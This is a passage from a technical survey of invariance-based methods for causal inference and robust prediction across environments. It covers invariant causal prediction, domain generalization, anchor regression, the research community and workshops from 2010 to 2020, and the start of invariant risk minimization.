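The number of sets doubles with each additional candidate. Thirteen candidates give 8,192 sets, and thirty give more than a billion. The search can stop early if the empty set passes or if two accepted sets have no variable in common, because the output must be empty. If the output is not empty, the search has to run to the end. Investigators can limit the size of the sets or select candidates in advance, as in the yeast study, but the guarantee then also requires that no true cause was dropped.

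A stronger assumption about the form of the relation can shorten the search. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for yes-or-no outcomes that occur when several conditions all hold, for instance when a patient has a certain mutation and a high level of a certain protein. The algorithm adds one condition at a time. It allows a condition only if, among the cases that the condition excludes, the outcome is equally common in every environment, and it stops when the outcome is also equally common in every environment among the remaining cases. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of candidates, but the outcome must follow a rule of this kind.

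Low power is harder to avoid. A true cause remains in the output only if every accepted set contains it, so one wrongly accepted set can remove it. In the simulations by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, the average overlap between the output and the true causes was at most about a third for a target with one cause and a tenth for a target with three, where 1 is a perfect match. For one target, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 lowered the power, because small errors in the fitted curves were then enough for the test to reject the true causes.

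ICP also needs a list of named variables, such as genes, prices or test scores, that includes the causes. Testing subsets of a photograph's pixels would not find a cow, because no fixed set of pixels corresponds to a cow in every picture.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has concentrated on how much computation the search for invariant sets requires and on what invariance can identify. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) analyses the computational complexity of this search. In one version of the problem, a single invariant variable is easy to find by checking each variable in turn, so the analysis concerns invariant sets containing at least a seventh of all the variables.

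*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) applies mixed-integer programming, which can optimize over yes-or-no choices such as whether to include a variable. It also reviews earlier alternatives to ICP. Causal Dantzig (2019) and NegDRO (2024) both estimate causal coefficients directly. Causal Dantzig assumes that interventions only add to the variables they affect, while NegDRO compares prediction errors across environments. Of the methods the paper reviews, only EILLS and Bayesian invariant prediction explicitly choose a subset of variables.

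Other researchers have replaced the accept-or-reject tests with probabilities. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) offers a probabilistic version of ICP. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) tests whether a mechanism is the same in all environments using a hierarchical model, the kind of model Gelman had recommended for combining populations.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that when the environments vary enough to satisfy two conditions, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects. If a patient's job determines the exposure X1 in the running example, the job and X1 together pass as well as X1 alone. Invariance therefore does not single out the direct causes, but they are the smallest set that passes. With limited data, finding them also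 requires the sets that fail to do so by a clear margin. The number of candidate variables adds only a logarithmic term to the required sample size, and most of the data is needed to estimate how Y depends on the variables in each set.

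## Causal assumptions in domain adaptation, 2013–2018

Invariant causal prediction is designed to find causes and can predict badly. If two hospitals are identical, its output is empty, so a forecaster who relied on it could only predict the average severity for every patient, even though the best predictor would use every measured variable. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues pointed this out in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), which Jonas Peters co-wrote, as he had the paper on invariant causal prediction. They and several other groups kept the idea of invariance but aimed for low error in a new environment, whether or not the predictor used only causes.

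### Domain generalization and feature matching

In domain adaptation, the learner has some data from the target, usually without labels. In domain generalization, it trains on several sources and sees nothing of the target until it has to make predictions. Gilles Blanchard and his colleagues studied this problem in 2011 and developed their approach further in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017). Their hypothesis is that the distribution of the inputs reveals which prediction rule an environment needs. The predictor therefore takes two arguments, an input x and the distribution P(X) in the environment that x came from. *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) gives the formula by which it compares training examples:

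k((P, x), (P′, x′)) = k(P, P′) · k(x, x′)

Two examples count as similar only if both their inputs and their environments' input distributions are similar.

The hypothesis holds in the example of exposure X1, severity Y and device reading X2. The variance of X2 − X1 is 1 + s, where s is the variance of the device's error, so s can be estimated from unlabeled patients. At hospital C it is 100. The best weight on the reading is then 1/(1 + s). But this depends on the noise in severity having variance 1 everywhere. If that variance can also change between hospitals, a variance of 5 for X2 − X1 could mean noise of variance 1 in severity and 4 in the device, or 4 in severity and 1 in the device. The inputs have the same distribution in both cases, but the best weight on the reading is 1/5 in the first and 4/5 in the second. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that earlier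 work had left open when the approach is effective and how to detect its failures.

In *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013), Krikamol Muandet, David Balduzzi and Bernhard Schölkopf proposed learning a transformation of the inputs that makes their distributions as similar as possible across the source domains while preserving the relation between inputs and labels. Many later methods also match feature distributions. Domain-adversarial networks, described in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), train the features so that a second classifier cannot predict which domain an example came from.

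Matching fails when the true causes have different distributions in different environments. Suppose exposure, X1, has variance 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B, and severity depends on it in the same way in both. A linear feature aX1 + bX2 has variance (a + b)² + 2b² in A and 4(a + b)² + 5b² in B. These are equal only if a and b are both zero, so requiring an exact match discards both variables, and with them the relation between exposure and severity that holds in both hospitals. Rescaling exposure separately in each hospital matches the distributions, but one rescaled unit then represents twice as much exposure in B as in A. The best single slope on rescaled exposure is 1.5, which gives a mean squared error of 1.25 in each hospital, while predicting severity with the original X1 gives an error of 1.

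If a classifier's features have the same distribution in two domains, it must make errors when a class is more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose more people smoke in one town than in another, and 50% of patients in the first and 10% in the second have a certain disease. A classifier whose features have the same distribution in both towns predicts the disease for the same share p of patients in each. Its error rate is at least |p − 0.5| in the first town and |p − 0.1| in the second, so the two rates sum to at least 0.4 however good the features are. The literature review in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes feature matching as popular and cites two papers from 2019 that criticize it.

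Sometimes the features need no adaptation. Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, study the earlier combination of risk factors X_C and symptoms X_E in regions that differ only in the distribution of risk factors. The probability of disease given both is proportional to P(Y|X_C)P(X_E|Y). Neither term depends on the region, so the relation learned in one region is correct in the other. Unlabeled data help here too, and in synthetic tests using them led to significantly fewer classification errors than reweighting the source data. The method requires knowing beforehand which inputs are causes and which are effects.

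### Invariant subsets of the inputs

Rojas-Carulla et al. weaken the covariate shift assumption by requiring only that P(Y|X_S) be the same in all environments, including the target, for some subset S of the inputs. Ordinary covariate shift is the case in which S contains every input. The direct causes of Y form such a subset if no intervention acts on Y, but other subsets may also qualify. Data from the source environments can be used to test whether P(Y|X_S) is the same across those environments, but not whether it will be the same in the target. They believe that nothing useful can be proved about an unseen target without an assumption of this type.

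Their main theorem is that predicting the mean of Y given X_S achieves the smallest possible worst-case squared error over all targets that keep P(Y|X_S). The proof pairs each such target with a second one, in which X_S and Y have the same joint distribution but the other inputs are independent of both. The other inputs don't help predict Y in the second target, so no rule has a lower error there than the one based on X_S. That rule ignores the other inputs, so its error is the same in both targets. Every other rule therefore has a worst-case error at least as large.

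In hospital A, such an adversary could replace the device with one that shows random numbers from the same distribution as the real readings. The error of (X1 + X2)/2 would rise from 0.5 to 2, while the error of X1 would stay at 1.

The team also compared the average errors, in new environments, of the rule based on S and a regression on the pooled data. Suppose the environments differ only in how strongly Y affects another input, Z := γY + noise, with γ drawn at random for each environment. If γ is zero on average, the rule based on S does at least as well as the pooled regression. Otherwise, it is guaranteed to do so only if γ varies enough.

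When S is unknown, the algorithm tests every subset for invariance, much as invariant causal prediction does. It then keeps the accepted subset with the lowest error on held-out source data, whereas invariant causal prediction takes the intersection of the accepted subsets. When two hospitals differ only in exposure, invariant causal prediction returns {X1}, but Rojas-Carulla's algorithm returns {X1, X2}, which also passes the test and has half the error. In hospital C, which has a poor device, {X1, X2} would give an error of 25.25. The algorithm can exclude an input only if that input's relation to Y changed among the sources.

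In simulations with three causes and three other inputs, the algorithm beat pooling. With more than five sources, it did as well as a regression restricted to the true causes. For larger problems, the team either selected candidates first with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, or used a greedy search, which adds or removes one input at a time and has no guarantee.

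The team then used the yeast data on which Peters and colleagues had tested their method. They chose ten predictor genes for each target gene and tried to predict the target's activity in a strain that lacked one of the ten, keeping that strain out of the training data. The deleted gene was a cause of the target in 39 problems and was strongly correlated with it but not a cause in another 269. Pooled regression did well on the first group and badly on the second, where always predicting the average worked comparatively well. The invariant subset gave reasonable predictions in both groups and did about as well as a regression built with prior knowledge of when to leave out the deleted gene. On a data set about schools, the method did no better or worse than pooling. The team suggests that the schools may not have differed enough.

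If some labeled target examples are available, discarding the inputs outside S wastes information. For hospital C, the team would hide the device readings from A and B and treat them as missing data. Data from all three hospitals would then help estimate how severity depends on exposure, while only C's data would be used to learn how its device behaves. The team gives no guarantee for this method.

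### Using unlabeled target data

Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, objected that a relation can hold in every source and still fail in the target, as it does in hospital C. Their method uses target data in which everything except Y has been measured. A context variable C1 equals 0 in the sources and 1 in the target, much like the S-nodes of a selection diagram, but the investigator does not have to know which variables it affects. Other context variables can record the dose of a drug or the laboratory. The method assumes that:

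- the measured variables do not affect the context variables and share no hidden causes with them;
- the data have no independences beyond those the causal graph implies;
- any conditional independence involving Y that holds in the sources also holds in the target;
- C1 does not affect Y directly.

Magliacane and colleagues call the last assumption strong but think the problem needs something like it. The assumption is reasonable in some genetic experiments, because deleting one gene should directly affect only that gene's activity.

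Under these assumptions, the learner needs a separating set, meaning variables that d-separate C1 from Y. The relation between Y and such a set is the same in the sources and the target. With a non-separating set, the relation changes, which causes transfer bias. Leaving out useful variables causes incomplete information bias. With hospital A as the source and B as the target, the lowest possible error in B is 0.8. A's best rule uses both inputs but has an error of 1.25 in B because of transfer bias. Using X1 alone as the prediction avoids transfer bias, but its error is 1 because it ignores the device. If the variance of the device's error had risen only from 1 to 1.5, A's rule would have had an error of 0.625, and ignoring the shift would have been better than dropping the device.

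Nobody can directly test whether a set separates C1 from Y, because Y is missing in the target, so the method infers it from other independences. Suppose the sources are city districts with different levels of pollution. In the source data, pollution predicts severity, but it adds nothing once exposure is known, and it doesn't predict the device reading once severity is known. It follows that exposure affects severity without a hidden common cause and that severity affects the reading. Since C1 does not affect severity directly, it can affect it only through exposure, which makes {X1} a separating set. The device works equally well in every district, so Rojas-Carulla's algorithm would have chosen {X1, X2}.

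The unlabeled target data help to determine whether the device's readings can be used too. If the readings relate to exposure differently in the target, the device has changed, because the assumptions rule out a direct change in the disease. If the relation is the same, both inputs are safe to use.

The algorithm ranks sets of inputs by their prediction error in the source domains. Starting with the best set, it uses an automatic theorem prover to check whether the results of the independence tests imply that the set is separating. It predicts with the first set proved separating and makes no prediction if there is none. In 200 simulated problems with three measured variables each, it made a prediction in 121. It did better than ordinary feature selection when the interventions were large and seemingly worse when they were small.

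The team also took blood measurements from 441 ordinary mice and about ten mice for each of 13 gene deletions, and made 1,000 small prediction problems from them. The method made no prediction for 170 of these and did about as well as ordinary feature selection on the rest. The experiment gives no evidence of a benefit on real data, though the samples were very small. The method could handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

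In 2015, Kun Zhang, Mingming Gong and Bernhard Schölkopf used several sources differently, for problems in which Y causes X. As Rojas-Carulla and colleagues summarize it, P(Y) and P(X|Y) may change independently of each other, and the target's P(X|Y) is a linear mixture of those in the sources. For example, if 90% of flu patients cough in one region and 50% in another, a hospital that treats equal numbers of flu patients from each should find that 70% cough. The learner then has to estimate only the mixing weights and the new P(Y), a much smaller task than learning P(X|Y) from scratch. The approach cannot handle a target whose P(X|Y) is not close to any mixture of those in the sources.

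### Anchor regression

Methods based on invariant subsets and separating sets both look for relations that do not change at all. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues argued in *Anchor regression* (2018) that this is often too cautious, because real disturbances are seldom unlimited and protecting against unlimited ones raises error in ordinary conditions.

Their method uses an anchor A, a variable such as the date or the experimental batch that may affect the others but that none of them affects. The anchor is needed only in training. With all variables centred on zero, they split the prediction error Y − bX into the part that a linear function of A can predict, written P_A(Y − bX), and the rest. If A is a set of group labels, the first part is each group's average error. The method chooses b to minimize

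E[((Y − bX) − P_A(Y − bX))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − bX))²]

At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the usual mean squared error, so the result is ordinary least squares. At γ = 0 the method subtracts everything A predicts from both X and Y, then regresses what remains of Y on what remains of X (partialling out). As γ grows without limit, the errors can no longer vary with A, and the result approaches instrumental variables regression. Economists use that method to estimate the effect of X on Y when the two have hidden common causes. It requires an instrument, a variable that affects X and is connected to Y only through X.

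The team gives an example with a hidden variable H. The anchor A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, all noise terms have variance 1, and

H := N_H
X := A + H + N_X
Y := X + 2H + N_Y

The effect of X on Y is 1. Substitution gives Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)N_X + N_Y, so the quantity to minimize is

γ(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1

and the solution is b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2). If a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift t, the mean squared error is the same expression with t² in place of γ. The table gives the errors for three shifts.

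| Method | Slope | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out (γ = 0) | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 28 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Instrumental variables (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With γ = 5, anchor regression has the smallest worst-case error of any slope for shifts of up to √5 (about 2.24). The causal slope does better only for shifts larger than about 3.5.

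The general theorem covers linear models in which a shift v is added to the equations for X, Y and H. For any b, the quantity that anchor regression minimizes equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts in the set

C = {v : vvᵀ ≼ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ}

Here M contains the direct effects of the anchors on each variable, and ≼ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. With a single anchor, C contains only shifts in the direction the anchor moves the variables, up to √γ times its typical effect in training. Ordinary least squares thus already protects against shifts as large as those in the training data.

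Unlike an instrument, an anchor may affect Y or the hidden variables directly. Suppose that A in the example acts on H instead of X, so that H := A + N_H and X := H + N_X. If A is replaced by a fixed shift t, the causal slope of 1 has an error of 5 + 4t², while the slope of 3, which anchor regression approaches as γ grows, has an error of 5 for every t. The true effect of X on Y is therefore a bad basis for prediction here, because X also carries information about H.

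Anchor regression protects only against the kinds of shift present in its training data. In the hospital example, all variables have mean zero in both A and B, and only their variances differ. With the hospital as the anchor, every rule has an average error of zero in each hospital, so the penalty has no effect and anchor regression gives the same rule as ERM for every positive γ.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., which they predicted from four weather variables with the day as the anchor. A γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90th percentile of daily error, 10% below that of least squares. For the 5th percentile, the best γ was about 0.35. They chose γ on the same held-out days they used to measure the gain, so the 10% is probably somewhat optimistic. In a second test, they looked for associations between genes in 13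 human tissues. The strongest associations in one tissue reappeared in others more often when the researchers ranked associations by their stability as γ varied. But a lasso regression fitted in one tissue predicted slightly worse in another than the average would have, so there was little predictive power to preserve.

### Conditional variance penalties for images

Christina Heinze-Deml and Nicolai Meinshausen applied a similar idea to images in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017). They distinguish core features, such as an animal's shape, from style features, such as the background or lighting, which may change in the target. Their estimator minimizes

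average loss + λC

where C is the average variance of the network's predictions, or of its loss, within groups of images that have the same label and show the same object. Only style should vary within a group. If a network gives three photographs of one cow, on pasture, in snow and on a beach, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of showing a cow, the variance is 0.06. A network that ignores the background would have a variance near zero.

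Penalizing the variance over all images also gives some protection, but only against distributions close to the training distribution. Penalizing the variance within groups is meant to protect against large changes of style. This requires knowing which images belong together, but not which environment each image came from. If a collection has only one photograph of each cow, the within-group penalty is zero.

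### What each method has to be told

| Method | What the learner needs | What it finds | Which changes it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal transfer | Environment of each example, and unlabeled target inputs when predicting | How the best rule depends on P(X) | Those that P(X) reveals |
| Feature matching | Environment of each example | Features with similar distributions | Those that leave the useful features' distribution alone |
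| Invariant subsets | Environment of each example | A subset S | Any that preserve P(Y given X_S) |
| Magliacane and colleagues | Context variables and unlabeled target data | Enough of the causal graph to find a separating set | Any that do not act on Y directly |
| Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf | Causal direction and several sources | How to mix the sources | New P(Y), and mixtures of the sources' P(X given Y) |
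| Anchor regression | An anchor and γ | Regression weights | Shifts like the anchor's, up to a limit |
| Conditional variance penalty | Which images show the same object | A network that varies little within groups | Changes of style |

Marginal transfer, feature matching and variance penalties all work with neural networks, which can learn features from pixels. The two subset searches select from predefined variables, although Rojas-Carulla and colleagues expected some transformations of the inputs, other than subsets, to have an invariant relation to Y.

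## The groups, textbooks and workshops that spread causal inference in machine learning, 2010–2020

Most of the early methods for learning from several environments came from a few groups in Tübingen, Zurich, Copenhagen and Amsterdam, whose members moved between the groups and wrote papers together. Transportability theory started at UCLA and had fewer advocates in machine learning. The two circles knew each other's work and, from 2014, appeared on the same conference programmes, so lack of contact doesn't explain why learning methods came to rely mainly on comparisons between data sets and only occasionally on selection diagrams.

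### Tübingen, Zurich, Amsterdam and Pittsburgh

In their 2012 paper on causal and anticausal learning, Schölkopf and colleagues wrote that they proved no theorems and hoped to interest machine learning researchers in causal inference. Five of the six authors worked at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and the sixth, Joris Mooij, worked in Nijmegen. By 2014 Mooij had moved to the University of Amsterdam, where he worked with Sara Magliacane on the method that searches for separating sets.

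Jonas Peters connected Tübingen with Zurich. He did his doctoral research in Tübingen and received the degree from ETH Zurich in 2012. The *Proceedings of the UAI 2014 Workshop Causal Inference* (Mooij, Janzing and colleagues, 2014) list him at ETH, and the *Proceedings of the UAI 2015 Workshop on Advances in Causal Inference* (Silva, Shpitser and colleagues, 2015) list him back in Tübingen. By 2017 he was in Copenhagen. He developed invariant causal prediction with two ETH statisticians, Peter Bühlmann and Bühlmann's former doctoral student Nicolai Meinshausen. Bühlmann had also helped to develop GIES and IDA, two of the methods that invariant causal prediction outperformed on the yeast data.

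Causal inference research at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh went back further. In 1993, Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a book on inferring parts of a causal graph from the conditional independences in data. Kun Zhang, another of the 2012 co-authors, linked this group to Tübingen. He and Spirtes reviewed the field in *Recent Methodological Advances in Causal Discovery and Inference* (2015). By 2017 Zhang was at Carnegie Mellon, as was Mingming Gong, who with Zhang and Schölkopf had developed the method of mixing several sources.

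### Los Angeles, Baltimore and Facebook

Elias Bareinboim completed his doctorate with Judea Pearl in 2014, then joined Purdue and moved to Columbia in 2019. Ilya Shpitser, an earlier doctoral student of Pearl's, had worked on the algorithm for computing causal effects within one population. sID extends that algorithm to two populations. Shpitser was at Southampton in 2013 and at Johns Hopkins by 2015.

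Suchi Saria's group, also at Johns Hopkins, builds predictive models for hospitals. Saria, Adarsh Subbaswamy and Peter Schulam presented "Learning Predictive Models That Transport" in 2018. It was one of the few machine learning papers of the time to start from selection diagrams.

David Lopez-Paz connected Facebook AI Research with Tübingen. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Tübingen and Cambridge, with Schölkopf as one of his supervisors, before joining the company's Paris laboratory. Léon Bottou, who worked in New York, had come to causal questions through online advertising. According to the organizers of a 2013 NIPS workshop on causality, he and others proposed making small random changes to the placement of advertisements to estimate the effects of other changes. Bottou, Lopez-Paz and Schölkopf wrote *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2017) with others. Bottou also supervised Martin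 Arjovsky's doctoral research at New York University. Arjovsky, Bottou and Lopez-Paz later wrote the paper on invariant risk minimization with Ishaan Gulrajani.

### What the textbooks taught about transfer

Pearl's *Causality* was the standard reference on causal graphs, but its second edition came out in 2009, two years before the first paper on selection diagrams. Pearl argued in the book that causal relations are more stable than probabilistic ones. For example, turning on a garden sprinkler has no effect on the rain, whatever else we know. Sprinkler use and rain are associated because both depend on the season, but the association disappears once we know the season. The book taught readers to compute the effect of an intervention from observations of the same population, but not how to apply the result to a different population.

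Peters, Dominik Janzing and Schölkopf wrote *Elements of Causal Inference* (2017) partly for machine learning students. Its table of contents lists chapters that connect causal models with machine learning. The first covers semi-supervised learning and covariate shift, much as the 2012 paper had, and a later one covers domain adaptation with invariant subsets of the inputs.

The same chapter describes half-sibling regression, a way to remove shared measurement errors. If a fault in a telescope disturbs its readings of many stars at once, the disturbance in one star's reading can be predicted from the other stars' readings and subtracted, leaving mostly that star's own signal. The method works because the stars are too far apart to influence one another, so their readings can be related only through the instrument.

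Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) use their preface to credit Mooij and Zhang with a part in much of the research, and to thank students in Karlsruhe, Zurich and Tübingen who read early versions of the book. MIT Press offers the book as a free download. Peters's page about the book has coding exercises that he wrote with Niklas Pfister. According to the page, the book won the American Statistical Association's award for causality in statistics education in July 2018.

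*The Book of Why* (2018), by Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, brought transportability to general readers. In an example from its last chapter, a company has studied an online advertisement in several cities and wants to know how well it would work in Arkansas. Selection diagrams show which studies can help and which of their results need adjusting. Pearl and Mackenzie also argue that machine learning systems of the time only found associations, and that questions about interventions require a causal model. This argument gave machine learning researchers a reason to want such a model, but the book has no procedure for training a predictor when the causal graph is unknown.

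Miguel Hernán and James Robins, epidemiologists at Harvard, published *Causal Inference: What If* in 2020, after making drafts available online for years. They discuss transportability briefly in the chapter on effects that differ between groups of people, and list three reasons why an effect may not carry over to a new population. The new population may contain a different mix of people, receive a different version of the treatment, or differ in how much people affect one another's outcomes, as when vaccinating one person protects others. This is useful to someone judging a trial, but the book is about estimating treatment effects and contains little about prediction in a new environment.

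Of the four books, only *Elements of Causal Inference* explained to machine learning students how to use labeled data from several environments. Anyone who wanted to use selection diagrams had to learn about them from research papers or from teaching such as Bareinboim's 2017 tutorial on data fusion at a conference on autonomous agents.

### Challenges and workshops

Competitions brought causal questions to machine learning researchers before the period's main methods existed. *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) describes a contest, which Spirtes helped organize, on predicting the effects of interventions by an outside agent. For a second contest in 2008, Mooij and Janzing supplied pairs of variables in which common sense shows which one is the cause, as described in *Distinguishing between cause and effect* (2010). *Causality: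 Objectives and Assessment* (2010), the proceedings of the workshop that discussed the results, mentions a lively debate about separating the idea of causality from particular models, such as graphical ones.

Isabelle Guyon, who had also led the first contest, ran a larger one on cause-effect pairs from March to September 2013. Entrants wrote programs that took samples of two variables, A and B, and returned a number. A large positive number meant that A caused B, a large negative number meant that B caused A, and a number near zero meant that neither caused the other. ChaLearn (2013), which organized the contest, credits ETH Zurich and the competition site Kaggle with hosting it. Guyon's slides, *Cause-Effect Pairs Challenge*, report 267 teams and 4,578 entries. Pearl's group publicized a second edition, which ended in June 2014, in the blog post *2nd Cause-effect pairs challenge* (2014).

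The competition's format ruled out the methods that Spirtes and Glymour had developed, because conditional independence tests cannot show the direction of an effect between two variables without a third. Entrants had to use other clues, such as whether the noise looks additive in one direction only, a clue that Schölkopf's group had been studying. The organizers doubted that pairs with a known answer represent the cases that scientists want to solve.

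The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) was the main meeting place for the different schools. According to the organizers of its 2021 workshop, UAI held a workshop on causal inference every year from 2012 to 2018. The first, announced in UAI's call for papers (2012), was about learning causal structure from data. The 2013 organizers, from places including Cambridge, ETH Zurich, Washington and Southampton, complained that methods had "grown apart, rather than together."

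Five of the six people who wrote the 2012 paper helped run the next workshop, UAI's *Causal Inference* (2014). Mooij, Janzing and Peters were organizers, and Zhang and Eleni Sgouritsa reviewed submissions. The organizers invited Bareinboim, whose talk was listed as "Generalizability of Causal and Statistical Relations". Several of the main developers of invariance methods therefore had the chance to hear about transport from one of its inventors a year before invariant causal prediction appeared. The bibliography site researchr lists Bareinboim and Mooij among the editors of the 2016 proceedings. Bareinboim chaired the 2017 workshop, with Zhang and Janzing among his co-organizers (UAI, *7th Causality Workshop*, 2017). The 2018 workshop, in California, was the last until 2021.

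The schools also met outside UAI, at a National Academy of Sciences colloquium on causal inference from big data, which the UCLA blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015) reported. The colloquium led to a special set of papers in the academy's journal in 2016, including Bareinboim and Pearl's paper on data fusion, the Tübingen paper on half-sibling regression, and a paper on gene experiments by Meinshausen, Mooij, Peters, Bühlmann and others.

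Workshops at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference (called NIPS until 2018), reached more people who trained neural networks. Two of them, *From 'What If?' To 'What Next?'* (2017) and *"Do the right thing"* (2019), were about using data to make better decisions, such as which treatment to give, and had little connection with invariance. *Causal Learning* (2018) was more closely connected with it. Two of its organizers, Christina Heinze-Deml, who had proposed conditional variance penalties with Meinshausen, and Anna Klimovskaia, came from ETH Zurich, according to the home pages listed in EasyChair's call for papers. The other four were Arjovsky, Bottou, Lopez-Paz and Maxime Oquab, according to the workshop's NeurIPS page.

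On the workshop's site, the organizers wrote that the hard problems of machine learning could not be solved by "simply performing inference on known causal graphs." They also thought that methods for estimating a graph were hard to scale and to combine with neural networks. They proposed that learning systems use causal ideas indirectly, for instance by looking for rules that hold in several environments. For this proposal they cited invariant causal prediction, conditional variance penalties, James Woodward's book on explanation and a handbook on the psychology of causal reasoning. They cited Pearl for counterfactual reasoning, but none of their 18 references was a paper on transportability. Bareinboim gave a talk on reinforcement learning, and transport came up mainly in short presentations by Magliacane's and Saria's teams.

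Two years later, the organizers of the NeurIPS workshop *Causal Discovery and Causality-Inspired Machine Learning* (2020) included Schölkopf, Spirtes, Zhang, Magliacane and Bareinboim, and its speakers included Glymour, Robins and Janzing. The title distinguishes causal discovery, which tries to find the causal structure, from causality-inspired methods, which borrow causal ideas to make learning systems more robust. Earlier events had often mixed the two.

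| Date | Conference and place | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2012 | UAI, Catalina Island | Causal Structure Learning |
| July 2013 | UAI, Bellevue | Approaches to Causal Structure Learning |
| December 2013 | NIPS, Lake Tahoe | Large-scale Experiment Design and Inference of Causal Mechanisms |
| 27 July 2014 | UAI, Quebec City | Causal Inference: Learning and Prediction |
| 16 July 2015 | UAI, Amsterdam | Advances in Causal Inference |
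| 29 June 2016 | UAI, Jersey City | Causation: Foundation to Application |
| 15 August 2017 | UAI, Sydney | Learning, Inference, and Decision-Making |
| 8 December 2017 | NIPS, Long Beach | From "What If?" To "What Next?" |
| 10 August 2018 | UAI, Monterey | Causal inference workshop |
| 7 December 2018 | NeurIPS, Montreal | Causal Learning |
| December 2019 | NeurIPS, Vancouver | "Do the right thing" |
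| 11 December 2020 | NeurIPS, online | Causal Discovery and Causality-Inspired Machine Learning |

### Essays for deep learning researchers

In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf wrote up talks he had given at machine learning conferences and at laboratories such as DeepMind. He observed that machine learning had adopted the graphical models Pearl helped create while mostly ignoring their causal meaning. He also pointed out that researchers often rearrange data to fit the assumption of a single distribution. For example, a reinforcement learning system may store its experiences and shuffle them before training.

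His example for newcomers is a web shop that recommends a laptop to somebody looking for a laptop rucksack. Purchases of the two are related, and a purchase of either gives the same amount of information about a purchase of the other. But people buy the rucksack because they already have a laptop, so the recommendation is probably useless. Recommending a product is an intervention, like bringing in storks to raise the birth rate.

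Schölkopf, a leading participant in this work, wrote in an essay that the link between causal modelling and robust models was entering the machine learning mainstream, but he gave no figures. The essay reached deep learning researchers again in April 2020, through a talk of the same name at the ICLR workshop *Causal Learning for Decision Making*.

In "Toward Causal Representation Learning" (2021), Schölkopf, Francesco Locatello, Yoshua Bengio and others considered how to learn a causal model's variables from raw data such as pixels, a problem that most earlier methods had avoided. They suggested that with a good set of variables, a change of environment alters only a few mechanisms. Bengio's involvement mattered for the paper's reception because he was one of the founders of deep learning and had sat on the panel at the 2018 workshop.

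## Invariant risk minimization, 2019

Searching through subsets of the inputs does not help with photographs, where the only inputs are pixels. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which trains a model to turn the raw input into features that have the same relation to the label in every training environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" uses an example of cows and camels, which follows a 2018 paper by Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona, to show how data from a second environment helps. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% of those in another. Also assume that camels are as common as cows and stand on pasture in 20% of their photographs in the first country and 10% in the second. A green background then indicates a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. A network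 trained on the pooled photographs would treat green as strong evidence of a cow. Comparing the two countries shows that the strength of this evidence varies, whereas an animal shaped like a cow is a cow in both.

### Reasons for leaving invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction assumes that a causal graph connects the measured variables. Arjovsky and colleagues call this awkward for images, because causal relations hold between the objects shown, not between pixels. There are also too many subsets of pixels for the method to test. Even the small two-colour images in their experiment have 392 inputs, and so about 10^118 subsets. The original method was also limited to linear models, although Heinze-Deml and colleagues had extended it to nonlinear models by then.

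Invariant causal prediction also rejects the true cause if the noise in Y varies between environments. This happens in Arjovsky's version of the example with exposure X1, severity Y and device reading X2, even though no other rule based on exposure predicts better than X1 in either environment. IRM requires only that the expected value of Y given its causes stay the same, and it allows the variance of the noise to change within a finite range.

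*Invariant Risk Minimization* also considers training for the worst case, which means minimizing the largest error among the training environments. It proves that, under standard technical conditions, the solution also minimizes some weighted average of the environments' errors. In the hospital example, any weighted average of A and B has a device noise variance between 1 and 4, so the best rule gives the reading a weight between 1/5 and 1/2, never zero.

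### Representations that elicit an invariant predictor

IRM splits the predictor in two. A data representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. (They use the word "classifier" for regression too.) Let R_e be the risk in environment e. The representation Φ elicits an invariant predictor if a single classifier is the best possible one in all the environments at once:

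w ∈ argmin over w′ of R_e(w′ ∘ Φ), for every e

With squared error or cross-entropy loss, the best classifier returns the expected label given the features. The condition then requires E[Y | Φ(X) = h] to be the same in every environment where the feature value h occurs. The landscape fails this condition because the expected label given green is 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. The condition must compare probabilities, since a classifier that only answered "cow" or "camel" would give the same answer for green in both countries.

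A representation that throws everything away can also pass, so IRM asks for a low error as well:

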